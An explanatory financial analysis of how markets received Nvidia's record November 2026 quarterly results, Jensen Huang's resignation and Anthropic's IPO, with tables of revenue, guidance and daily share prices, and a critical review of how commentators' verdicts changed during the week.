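# How investors received Nvidia's November 2026 results in the week of Anthropic's IPO

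## The AI trade before Nvidia reported

Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most of the world's large AI systems, reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on Tuesday 17 November 2026. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, held the largest initial public offering on record and closed 17% above its offering price, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). Nvidia's shares still lost about 23% that week. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports a 14% loss on Friday alone.

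The AI trade is investors' name for buying shares in companies they expect to profit from AI, mainly chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers. It had been losing money since early October, and commentators presented Nvidia's results and Anthropic's debut as two tests of whether it could recover. Nvidia's results came at an awkward time because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before.

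### What Nvidia's results measure

Nvidia designs processors that carry out many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training and running an AI model requires. It also sells the networking equipment that connects thousands of these processors. Its main buyers are companies that own data centers. The largest, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Smaller firms called "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave and Nebius, borrow heavily to buy chips and then rent out the computing power. AI developers rent much of their computing from both groups, so their demand reaches Nvidia through these companies. The technology analyst Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Nvidia Reigns On* that data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue, or about 93%.

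That concentration is why investors treat the company's results as a gauge of all AI spending. When a cloud company expects more demand for AI, it orders chips well ahead, and Nvidia books the sale on delivery. Each cloud company publishes only its own spending, and that figure also includes land, buildings and power. Nvidia's revenue includes the chip purchases of nearly all of them, and its forecast for the next quarter is based partly on orders it already has. Investors were already using the results this way in 2025, when Gulf Times' *US tech stock investors turn to Nvidia results for next cues* described the company as a bellwether for AI shares and the "epicentre" of the build-out.

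A strong quarter at Nvidia is good evidence that customers were still buying chips, but much weaker evidence that they make enough money from AI to keep buying. Investors had begun to doubt in October whether customers were making enough. Nvidia also invests in some of its customers and guarantees some of their financing, so it has helped to pay for part of the demand it reports.

Those financial ties also meant that trouble at Nvidia could spread. In *美股点金丨英伟达将AI板块带入迷茫期，下周三大风险事件如何搅动美股？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 樊 (2026) cited these ties as one reason uncertainty at Nvidia had raised doubts about the whole industry's staying power. Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise Financial, told Yicai that investors were trying to work out what the AI theme looked like without Huang, who had been willing to use Nvidia's balance sheet to support the expansion.

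### Why a share price can fall on good results

A share is a claim on many years of a company's future profit, so its price reflects what investors expect that profit to be. If they expect an excellent quarter, they buy before the results come out, and the price rises then. On the day of the results, the only news is how they differ from what investors expected.

Investors usually measure that gap from the consensus estimate, the average of analysts' forecasts. For Nvidia's quarter, the consensus was revenue of $109.10 billion and earnings up 90.4% from a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). Investors often care more about guidance, a company's own forecast of its coming revenue or profit, because the reported quarter is already over. Analysts expected Nvidia to forecast about $125 billion for the following quarter,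 according to Parekh.

Even a company that beats both figures can see its shares fall. The arithmetic runs through the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share (a "forward" ratio uses forecast profit). Rearranged, it gives

share price = forecast profit per share × forward price-earnings ratio.

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share next year and pay 20 times that, or $100, for each share. The company reports good results and forecasts rise to $5.50, but investors will now pay only 17 times forecast profit. The share price falls 6.5% to $93.50, even though the profit forecast has risen 10%. The ratio of price to forecast profit falls when interest rates rise, because distant profits are then worth less today, or when investors lose confidence in the years beyond the forecast.

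By one measure, prices contained less optimism by mid-November than one might think. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Wealth, pointed out in 樊's article that technology shares in the S&P 500 traded at 17 times forecast profit, against 18 for the index as a whole. They had not been cheaper than the index since 2017, and Lerner concluded that they already reflected a good deal of bad news. This is a fair argument against the idea that the shares were simply too expensive. But the ratio would also be low if investors had stopped believing the profit forecasts, and the ratio alone can't show which explanation is right.

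Stocks had fallen after good Nvidia results in November 2025. Quartz reported that the S&P 500 swung by about three percentage points, from a gain to a loss, after the company published "blockbuster" figures.

Nvidia publishes its results after the New York market closes at 4 p.m., so investors first react in after-hours trading, where fewer people buy and sell and prices can easily reverse by morning. When the market closed on 17 November, it was 5 a.m. on 18 November in Beijing, so the results came out on the 17th in the United States and on the 18th in Asia. The first full New York session after the results was on the 18th.

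Anthropic faced a different test, because commentators usually judge an initial public offering (IPO) by whether the shares stay above the offer price. In an IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time, at a price it sets with its banks the evening before trading starts. Most people can't buy at that price. Anthropic's offer price was $83, and its shares opened at $111.50, according to Xinhua, so the first buyers in the open market paid about a third more than the investors who were allotted shares by the banks.

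### From the October record to 16 November

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached its record on 6 October, when Nvidia's market value was about $5.8 trillion. By the end of trading on 13 November, Nvidia's value had fallen by about a third, to $3.9 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *英伟达管理层巨变下 AI投资将迎财报与IPO双重考验* (2026).

The first heavy selling came at the end of October, when the big technology companies reported their results. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) described how Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which showed soaring revenue, had briefly cheered investors before then. Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising, partly because of its own AI search feature, and its shares dropped 13%, their worst day on record. Amazon reported plunging free cash flow, the money left over after investment. Intel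 forecast a long slowdown in personal computer sales because the AI boom had driven up the price of memory chips, and its shares fell 29% in a day. The Nasdaq finished its worst month in more than a year. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026), summarizing a BBC report, attributed the selling to the enormous cost of AI and doubts about whether it would pay off. Alphabet and Amazon are among the companies whose spending becomes Nvidia's revenue.

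The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November after a campaign in which data centers had become unpopular. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall in suppliers' shares on 5 November directly to the vote. An index of chip stocks fell by as much as 11.2% during trading that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data center capacity that the US was expected to add in 2028. The neoclouds were in particular difficulty because higher interest rates had already made it harder for them to borrow, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

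The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% that day to close at 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Traders call a fall of at least 10% from the latest peak a correction. Reuters later wrote that the close of 24,556.89 on 16 November had confirmed one, but the index had already closed below that level on 5 November.

Up to this point Nvidia had fallen with its industry, and by less than some of its rivals. It was down 9% when Reuters filed its story on 5 November, while Advanced Micro Devices, its nearest competitor, had lost 15%. The following week, the Nasdaq gained 3.53% and the S&P 500 gained 2.51%, according to 樊 (2026), in *下周外盘看点丨英伟达迎财报大考，Anthropic冲刺“史上最大IPO”*. CoreWeave gave its lenders some comfort with a plan to borrow against customers' contracts and prepayments. But Nvidia lost more than 13% that week, when Huang resigned, and fell for the sixth week in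 a row, its longest such run since October 2012.

Nvidia's shareholders lost $573 billion that week, which Parekh, citing The Wall Street Journal, gave as the largest weekly loss of market value for any company on record. The loss was so large partly because of Nvidia's size, since a 13% fall in almost any other company would come to far less. It made up roughly 30% of the decline since early October, which totaled about $1.9 trillion. The other 70% came before the week in which Huang resigned, so his resignation can't account for most of the decline.

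The broader market fell again on Monday 16 November, the day before the results. The Nasdaq lost 2.3% and Nvidia lost 4.2%. Reuters again blamed Huang's departure. Parekh put Nvidia's value at $3.7 trillion around the time it reported, which left Apple as the world's most valuable company.

### How the previews defined the two tests

By the weekend, some news outlets were describing the week ahead as a double test for AI. The Israeli business daily Globes, in *5 אירועים שיטלטלו את השווקים השבוע* (2026), announced "two dramatic tests" for the industry, and 中财网 used nearly the same phrase. The German preview *Wochenvorschau KW 47* (2026) went further, saying the week would decide how much longer the AI rally could last. Fitzgerald and Combs (2026), in *Nvidia earnings and Anthropic IPO lead crucial week for AI bulls*, cited an analyst who thought both events could lift the AI trade.

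The previews set at least two standards for judging Nvidia's results. 金融界's *超级周！Anthropic冲刺上市，英伟达、美联储重磅来袭* (2026) focused on demand: how fast the data center business had grown, whether customers still wanted as many AI chips, and whether guidance for the next quarter could support existing expectations. Nvidia could meet this standard with strong enough figures, and the first benchmark was the revenue forecast of about $109 billion.

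In *英伟达蒸发2万亿美元！Anthropic IPO箭在弦上，芯片股能否迎来转机* (2026), a third article by 樊, analysts mainly wanted to know how Nvidia would fare without Huang, which a revenue figure of almost any size could hardly have settled. Chris Weston, head of research at the broker Pepperstone, said Nvidia might well beat forecasts by a wide margin again, but investors would be trying to value its 2028 and 2029 financial years, when it might have nobody to fight for its competitive advantage as Huang had. Others wanted to know who the next permanent chief executive would be, or whether Nvidia would support its share price with the $235 billion in buybacks it was still authorized to make. Analysts at TD Cowen said that customers or suppliers breaking away would be a clear sign of instability. Cody Acree of StoneX expected management to avoid most questions about Huang.

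Weston also said that option prices, which reflect how large a move traders expect, implied a swing of about 7% in Nvidia's shares after the results. For a company worth $3.8 trillion, that is about $270 billion in either direction, so traders expected a large move even if the numbers were good.

The standard for judging Anthropic's IPO was vaguer. The company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, raising up to $64.4 billion. 中财网 put the resulting valuation at up to $1.4 trillion, and Globes at up to $1.2 trillion. The higher figure looks right, because the Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its shares closed near $97 on the first day. That implies about 18 billion shares, which would be worth $1.4 trillion at $78 each. 中财网 called the debut a real-time indicator of feeling about AI and warned that disappointing events could make investors more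 wary of the AI trade, but gave no figure for what would disappoint. Chris Beauchamp, chief market strategist at the broker IG, said only that Nvidia's troubles had made a strong showing by Anthropic more important than ever.

Some investors had the opposite worry, that a very successful IPO would hurt the market. 财联社's *Anthropic超级IPO本周“出鞘” 美股AI信仰面临最严苛大考？* (2026) reported widespread concern that people would sell shares they already owned to buy Anthropic's. One worrying example was the rocket company SpaceX, which went public on 12 June, almost exactly at the top of a rally in chip stocks. 樊 also cited figures from the trade body Sifma showing that peak years for IPOs had tended to come before falling markets, but warned that the record held just two cases, 2000 and 2021. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the mechanism is plausible. It meant that the IPO and Nvidia's results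 were not independent tests, because a fund that wanted Anthropic's shares and had no spare cash could sell Nvidia's to raise it.

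## What Nvidia reported and forecast on 17 November

Nvidia's revenue for the quarter and its forecast for the next quarter were about 6% and 4% above analysts' expectations, respectively. The quarter ended on 25 October, more than two weeks before Jensen Huang resigned, so all the sales and profits in the table date from his time as chief executive. The figures come from the results releases Nvidia published in August and on 17 November. The year-earlier data center figure is calculated from the growth rate.

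| | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Previous quarter | Year earlier | Change on quarter | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8bn | $96.2bn | $57.0bn | +20% | +103% |
| Data center revenue | $107.6bn | $89.0bn | $51.2bn | +21% | +110% |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% | −0.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Operating income | $77.5bn | $63.7bn | $36.0bn | +22% | +115% |
| Net income | $65.3bn | $59.7bn | $31.9bn | +9% | +105% |
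| Profit per share | $2.70 | $2.46 | $1.30 | +10% | +108% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Operating income is the amount left after also subtracting research, salaries and other running costs, and it was 67% of Nvidia's revenue. Net income is the final profit, after tax and any gains or losses from outside the main business.

### Results against expectations

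Nvidia's revenue beat the consensus estimate of $109.1 billion by $6.7 billion. Analysts had expected $101.87 billion from data centers, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), so data centers produced about 85% of that excess.

Nvidia reported adjusted profit of $2.68 a share, against a consensus of $2.48. Companies publish adjusted figures alongside those required by American accounting rules (GAAP), leaving out items they consider unrepresentative. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia now deducts the cost of paying staff in shares from its adjusted profit, so the $2.68 is a stricter measure than the adjusted profits it used to publish. Wheatley wrongly describes the adjusted figure as excluding that cost.

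Nvidia also beat its own August guidance of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%. Phillips (2026) noted in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* that the result was well above even the top of that range, $110.16 billion. The analysts' average forecast was only 1% above the middle of Nvidia's range, so beating the guidance was nearly the same achievement as beating the consensus. Some investors were probably hoping for more than either figure, since Weston, for one, had thought another wide beat quite possible.

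Some of the extra revenue came from China, where the August guidance had assumed no sales of data center processors. *‘Hope Against Hope’ in AI. Nvidia, Washington & Anthropic. ARD #208* (Parekh, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia sold about $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips there during the quarter. Nvidia has since stopped selling them there, although the US government still allows the sales. These sales made up just under a third of the $7.8 billion by which revenue exceeded the middle of the guidance range. Without them, Nvidia would have reported about $113.4 billion, still above the range.

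### Why net income rose more slowly

Operating income rose 22% from the previous quarter but net income rose only 9%, almost entirely because investment gains had raised net income in the previous quarter. In the accounts that Nvidia (2026) published in August, operating income was $63.7 billion and "other income" added $7.8 billion, nearly all of it gains on shares that Nvidia owned in other companies. After $11.8 billion in tax, net income was $59.7 billion. Under accounting rules, a company must count a rise in the value of many of its shareholdings as income even if it sells none of them. The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia's stakes were in its own customers. In the first quarter the gains had been about twice as large, at $15.9 billion.

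These gains had almost disappeared by the third quarter. Adjusted profit excludes them, so the gap between adjusted profit and net income is a rough measure of their size. That gap shrank from 24 cents a share in the second quarter to 2 cents in the third. Nvidia's tax rate also suggests the gains were small. The company expects to pay between 16% and 18% this year, so its net income of $65.3 billion implies profit before tax of $77.7 billion to $79.6 billion, at most about $2 billion more than operating income. Adjusted profit is the better guide to how the chip business did. It rose 20.7% per share, close to the growth in operating income.

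At the end of July Nvidia held $42.8 billion of listed shares and $51.2 billion of securities that don't trade on an exchange. If the listed shares are worth less at the end of January than they were in October, Nvidia will also have to report that loss.

### The forecast for the next quarter

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to the end of January. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion. Oreskovic (2026) observed in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that even the bottom of the range, $126.1 billion, was higher than the analysts' figure.

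The outlook, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reprints, is less impressive than it looks because the quarter includes an extra week. Revenue averaged $8.9 billion a week in the 13 weeks to 25 October, and the forecast of $130 billion over 14 weeks comes to $9.3 billion a week. Weekly revenue would therefore grow by 4%, compared with 12% for the quarterly total. Analysts presumably allowed for the extra week, since companies set their fiscal calendars long in advance, so Nvidia still beat expectations. The guidance may also be cautious. August's forecast was 7% too low, and if the new one is too low by as much, weekly revenue will rise by about 12%.

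Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%. At the middle of that range, and after an expected $11 billion of operating expenses, operating income would be about $82 billion. That is 6% more than in the third quarter but slightly less per week.

Investors already knew about the margins. Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive when Huang left, had given the same range on the August earnings call, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She blamed the price of memory chips and expected margins to settle at 72% to 73% the following year, once Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

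### Fiscal 2028

Nvidia's fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, so it roughly matches calendar 2027. In August the company had forecast revenue growth of about 70% for that fiscal year. According to Wheatley, one of investors' main questions before the call was whether Nvidia would abandon that forecast. Kress raised it to 75%. Oreskovic (2026) put the increase at "$20 billion or more" in *Will Anthropic IPO investors get Nvidia's message*, published in Fortune's newsletter.

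The sum is easy to check. Fiscal 2027 consists of three reported quarters and one forecast, in billions of dollars:

81.62 + 96.22 + 115.84 + 130.00 = 423.68

Five percent of $423.68 billion is $21.2 billion, so Fortune's figure is right. It holds at either end of the fourth-quarter range too.

But the outlook for fiscal 2028 improved by more than that, because expected revenue for fiscal 2027 also rose. Before the results, consensus estimates for the last two quarters implied fiscal 2027 revenue of $412 billion. Growth of 70% would have brought fiscal 2028 revenue to about $700 billion. The new figures imply $741 billion. A little over half of the $41 billion difference comes from the higher growth rate, and the rest comes from the higher fiscal 2027 revenue.

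To reach $741 billion, Nvidia would have to average $185 billion a quarter, compared with the $130 billion it expects in the current one. It would get there by growing about 15% every quarter, which is slower than the 18% and 20% growth of the last two quarters. In dollars, the first quarterly increase would be about the same as the $19.6 billion Nvidia had just added, and the fourth would be about $30 billion.

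According to the transcript, Kress announced the original 70% forecast in the opening remarks of the August call, so in November she was revising a number she had presented herself. Oreskovic, who attributed the original forecast to Huang, found the increase especially striking. The increase is a weaker sign of independence from Huang than the newsletter suggests, though Nvidia still chose to raise the forecast after losing him.

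### Supply and demand

In August Kress had called the 70% forecast a "supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to roughly a doubling, but Nvidia did not expect to get enough components to deliver it, and thought supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. A company in that position can raise its forecast when it finds more components, even if demand hasn't changed. On the November call Kress cited both better supply and continued strong demand. The higher forecast is therefore decent evidence that Nvidia still expected to sell everything it could make, but much weaker evidence that customers wanted more chips than they did in August.

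Kress also said that Nvidia's supply agreements extended to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Customers, suppliers and partners were "100% behind us", she told analysts, and leaders of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, were at Nvidia's offices that week. TD Cowen's analysts had named a break with customers or suppliers as the sign of instability to watch, and Kress reported none. She was not a neutral source, as the board's chair had just ruled out reinstating Huang on the same call. Kerravala put more weight on the guidance, because the quarter had ended too early to show how Nvidia would manage without its founder.

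Much of the call concerned Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of AI systems, which combines its Vera general-purpose processors with its Rubin AI chips. Nvidia began shipping it in August and called it the fastest product ramp-up in its history. The largest cloud companies got the systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, Grace Blackwell. Parekh puts Vera Rubin's revenue in its first quarter at almost $20 billion, or nearly 19% of data center revenue. Kress had predicted 20% in August, so most of the quarter's surprise must have come from older products, including the Hopper chips that went to China.

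Blackwood notes that Nvidia did not disclose how many Vera Rubin systems it shipped or their average price. This makes it hard to tell how much of the growth comes from selling more systems and how much from selling more expensive ones. Price is clearly a factor, since Kress said in August that Nvidia's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data center capacity had risen from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

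### The $2.5 trillion backlog

After the call, Parekh wrote that the "cloud backlog" had risen to $2.5 trillion from $2 trillion three months before, taking the new figure from a summary of the call's opening remarks. The article's summary graphic lists a "$2.5 trillion backlog" among the things Nvidia's investors had received. A reader could easily mistake this for Nvidia's order book, which would then equal almost six years of sales at the fiscal 2027 rate.

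The August transcript confirms the earlier number and shows that it refers to the cloud industry's backlog. Kress cited a "cloud industry backlog now greater than $2 trillion" while explaining why the five largest cloud companies were likely to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. A cloud company's backlog is the value of the contracts its customers have signed for services it has yet to provide. The money will go to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft over several years, and they will spend only part of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gave no comparable total for its own products in August, though Kress said that every major hyperscaler had ordered Vera Rubin.

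The cloud backlog still matters to Nvidia because a cloud company with signed contracts has a reason to keep buying chips. The backlog's value depends on whether the customers can pay. On the same call, Kress said that the leading AI developers were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Nvidia expected roughly a quarter of its fiscal 2028 business to come from demand that it would support with its own balance sheet. At the new forecast, that would be about $185 billion. In November, Kress promised that support for the neoclouds would be "disciplined and selective".

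### Whether customers earn a return

Nvidia's results could not resolve October's doubt about whether the buyers of AI chips would earn back what they paid. Kress had offered some evidence in August that they would, saying that every cloud company Nvidia served was using its chips fully and that the largest ones were reporting faster revenue growth and wider profit margins. A good return requires high use because, as Blackwood observes, a large installation creates value only if its operator keeps the whole system working efficiently. But an operator can run a data center at full capacity and still charge too little to cover its costs.

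Some of the customers using that capacity are also paying with investors' money. Kress said that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, and that the companies spent roughly 70% of such funding on computing. That comes to about $280 billion in six months, well above Nvidia's revenue of $178 billion in its own first half. The spending brings cloud companies real revenue and supports orders for chips. How long it continues depends partly on whether the AI companies eventually earn enough from their own customers.

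Nvidia may not yet have received all the cash from its record quarter. In the second quarter, customers' unpaid bills rose by $22.3 billion, partly because Nvidia had given some large buyers with good credit ratings longer to pay. Free cash flow fell from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion even as revenue grew 18%. Investors normally get Nvidia's 10-Q, the detailed report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on the day of the results, but this time Nvidia said it would file the third-quarter report in "the coming weeks".

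The customers' returns will take longer to appear. If they write off their equipment over five years, the $107.6 billion they spent with Nvidia's data center business this quarter would add about $21.5 billion a year to their costs into 2031, before buildings, staff or electricity.

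## How prices and verdicts changed from Tuesday to Friday

Investors welcomed Nvidia's results at first, and the shares rose more than 5% on Tuesday evening. They were still up when the New York market opened on Wednesday but fell below Tuesday's close within fifteen minutes. They ended that day lower, fell again on Thursday, when Anthropic began trading, and lost another 14% on Friday. Commentators had expressed relief on Tuesday night, but on Friday evening they were talking of a bust.

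| Session | Nvidia's close | Change | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 13 Nov | $162.85 | −2% | about 7,561 | about 25,135 | Day after Huang's resignation |
| Mon 16 Nov | about $156 | about −4% | about 7,420 (−1.9%) | 24,556.89 (−2.3%) | US restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in third countries |
| Tue 17 Nov | $156.14 | little changed | 7,340.53 (−1.1%) | 24,328.38 (−0.9%) | Nvidia reports after the close |
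| Wed 18 Nov | about $151 | −3.3% | 7,323.63 (−0.2%) | 24,429.89 (+0.4%) | Federal Reserve minutes point to a December rate rise; Anthropic sets its offer price |
| Thu 19 Nov | $145.98 | −3.3% | 7,175.83 (−2.0%) | 23,879.20 (−2.3%) | Anthropic begins trading |
| Fri 20 Nov | $125.53 | −14.0% | 6,910.39 (−3.7%) | 22,617.73 (−5.3%) | Reuters reports that the SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting |
| Whole week | | −22.9% | −8.6% | −10.0% | |

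The index closes for Wednesday and Friday come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) and *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Tuesday's and Thursday's closes are calculated from the point changes in those reports. The starting levels are calculated the same way from Monday's prices in 信報財經新聞's *美股走勢丨輝達季績兼Anthropic上市 道指跌逾200點*. Nvidia's starting price comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Earnings Put Sales Outlook in Focus After Jensen Huang’s Exit* (2026).

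Nvidia's Wednesday close of about $151 is an estimate, based on Thursday's close in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026) and a 3.3% fall on Thursday. Semblen's *AI and chip stocks fall before Nvidia earnings*, a digest of news coverage, gives falls of 2.9% for Wednesday and 3.3% for Thursday. These two figures are inconsistent, because a 2.9% fall on Wednesday would make Thursday's fall 3.7%.

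### The record weekly loss

*Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost about $901 billion of market value in the week, the largest one-week loss on record for any company. The previous record was the $573 billion Nvidia lost the week before, which brings its two-week loss to about $1.5 trillion. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst week since October 2008.

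Friday accounted for about $494 billion of the week's loss, or 55%. Shareholders lost about $162 billion over Monday and Tuesday, before the results came out, about $125 billion on Wednesday and about $120 billion on Thursday. These are rough estimates based on about 24.1 billion shares, the number implied by the week's total loss and the $37.32 fall in the share price.

At Thursday's close, Nvidia was down 10.4% for the week, or about $407 billion, which was less than it lost in the week Huang resigned. Anyone writing that evening was therefore describing a bad week that was still milder than the one before it. By Friday evening, it had become the worst week any company had ever had.

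Option prices had implied a 7% swing after the results, but Nvidia's shares fell by less than half that on Wednesday and by 6.5% over Wednesday and Thursday combined. On Friday, three days after the results, they fell by twice the expected swing.

### Relief on Tuesday night

The shares rose 2.3% just after the release. About half an hour after the market closed, Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates in first report since Huang’s exit* (2026) said the forecast gave investors "some relief" after a resignation that had plunged the company into crisis. Within another hour the shares were up nearly 4%, but still down about 17% for the year, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026).

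The most favorable verdict came from an Australian investment site before dawn in New York on Wednesday. The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Catch A Bid, As Earnings Beat-and-Raise Clears First Hurdle* (2026) argued that any slowdown in data center revenue would have been a serious warning for the whole AI trade, that none had appeared, and that markets had "collectively sighed in relief". Data center revenue had more than doubled in a year, which supports the claim that it had not slowed, but the market reaction described was in trading outside normal hours. The Bull also noted that 48 brokers in one tracked set recommended buying Nvidia and 13 recommended holding it. In their view, the 28% fall in the month before the results had already removed much of the excess from the price.

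At 4:56 a.m. on Wednesday, Fortune sent out its technology newsletter, in which Oreskovic wrote that Nvidia's report showed demand for AI services "still running hot", which would "no doubt" help Anthropic to price its shares at the higher end. The newsletter quoted Tuesday evening's gain of more than 5% in Nvidia's shares, but by then they were up only about 3% in early trading. On Wednesday evening Anthropic set its price at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had originally planned.

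Oreskovic was more careful about the days ahead. He said "the big question" was what would happen once Anthropic began trading, and compared it with SpaceX, whose shares soared in their first days and then quickly came back down.

Some commentators had doubts even while the shares were rising. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* (2026), published at about 11 p.m. New York time on Tuesday, granted that Colette Kress had signaled accelerating demand, but said that Nvidia still faced questions about past deals and the succession. Because it treated the sales figures separately from the company's other problems, neither the falling share price nor anything else that happened by Friday contradicted its judgment.

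### Wednesday's reversal

Nvidia opened higher on Wednesday and was up more than 2.5% at one point. It had turned negative by 9:45 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价转跌，此前一度涨超2.5%* (2026), so the rally lasted at most 15 minutes of regular trading.

The Federal Reserve also released the minutes of its October meeting that day, which showed that almost all policymakers expected to raise interest rates again in December. Fed governor Christopher Waller said the same day that a half-point rise was probably needed unless the Fed clearly signaled another increase for January. Higher rates tend to hurt shares like Nvidia's, and the minutes may have deepened the fall in the afternoon. They didn't start it, because the Fed publishes its minutes at 2 p.m., more than four hours after Nvidia's gain had vanished.

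A better explanation is that doubts analysts had raised before the report remained. According to Semblen's summary of the day's coverage, analysts said the figures had not resolved questions about the returns on AI spending or about Nvidia's leadership.

Verdicts on Wednesday's market were gloomier than the price changes warranted. CNA's *Stocks slide despite bumper Nvidia profits, Anthropic IPO* (2026), published by the Singapore broadcaster about an hour after the close, described stocks falling "across the board" amid uncertainty about the industry. But the Nasdaq Composite, the most technology-heavy index, rose 0.4%. The S&P 500 slipped, but Xinhua's figures show energy and health companies leading the losses, with energy down 3.5% on a day when oil prices fell. The sector that includes retailers gained 2.2% after strong results from several store chains. It's hard to attribute much of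 this to AI.

dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026) came closer when it wrote that Nvidia's strong figures had given the Nasdaq no more than a breather. Nvidia is one of the index's largest members, so for the index to rise while Nvidia lost 3.3%, plenty of other shares must have gone up. Perhaps investors took the results as better news for Nvidia's industry than for Nvidia, though a gain of 0.4% on one day is thin support for that idea.

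### Thursday and the second test

Euronews' *Anthropic's record IPO lands as Nvidia suffers its worst run since 2008* (2026) appeared at about 12:30 a.m. in New York on Thursday, about eleven hours before Anthropic's shares began trading on the exchange. It reported Anthropic's record share sale alongside Nvidia's losing streak, with Nvidia heading for its seventh weekly loss in a row. This was accurate as of Wednesday night, but the article appeared too early to cover Anthropic's trading, the second of the two tests.

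On Monday, 信報財經新聞 quoted Joachim Klement, head of strategy at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, as saying the market would judge Anthropic's debut by how far investors' orders exceeded the shares on offer and by how the shares then traded. He thought a strong start would help lift confidence in the AI industry. Parekh called the debut the biggest test yet of the public market's appetite for a leading AI developer.

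Anthropic closed its first day 17% above the offer price, but the S&P 500 lost 2.0%, the Nasdaq lost 2.3%, and Nvidia fell to its lowest close in a year. *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the IPO "failed to revitalise faded enthusiasm" for AI as an early spike in Anthropic's shares ebbed.

In the same report, Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, said that the money going into Anthropic was "coming from somewhere" and that investors were rearranging their portfolios to make room. Some investors had worried about this before the IPO. Because of these shifts, Ellerbroek would not read much into Thursday's trading in either direction.

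Even so, Ellerbroek had become less enthusiastic about AI. He had lowered his expectations for data center spending over the previous month or two, citing Nvidia's crisis and the midterm elections. He expected data centers to cost more and take longer to build.

Thursday's selling went well beyond AI. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which is less weighted toward technology, lost 2.2%, about as much as the Nasdaq. Walmart slipped on a disappointing sales forecast, and traders put the chance of a quarter-point rate rise in December at about 94%. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices fell sharply after the investigative outlet Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund was betting against the shares. With so much else happening, Thursday's prices are weak evidence of whether investors approved of Anthropic.

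### Friday

The selling on Friday began in Asia, where the main Japanese and South Korean indexes each fell more than 5% before New York opened. Nvidia then slid throughout the day:

| New York time | Nvidia's share price | Below Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. (open) | $143.54 | 1.7% |
| 9:43 a.m. | $139.43 | 4.5% |
| 2:40 p.m. | $130.91 | 10.3% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | $125.53 | 14.0% |

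The price at 9:43 a.m. is from 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅扩大至4.5%，报139.430美元/股* (2026). The opening and afternoon prices are from 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA (NVDA) Stock Falls 8.8% Today* (2026). The 8.8% in that headline understates the fall because it is calculated from the opening price.

Phillips attributes "the last push" to a Reuters report that afternoon that SEC staff were scrutinizing Nvidia's accounting. As that wording implies, the report can have caused only part of the fall, because nearly a third of the day's loss came in the first 15 minutes, long before the report. The SEC's interest was not entirely new, since Semblen records that The Wall Street Journal had reported a civil investigation on Tuesday.

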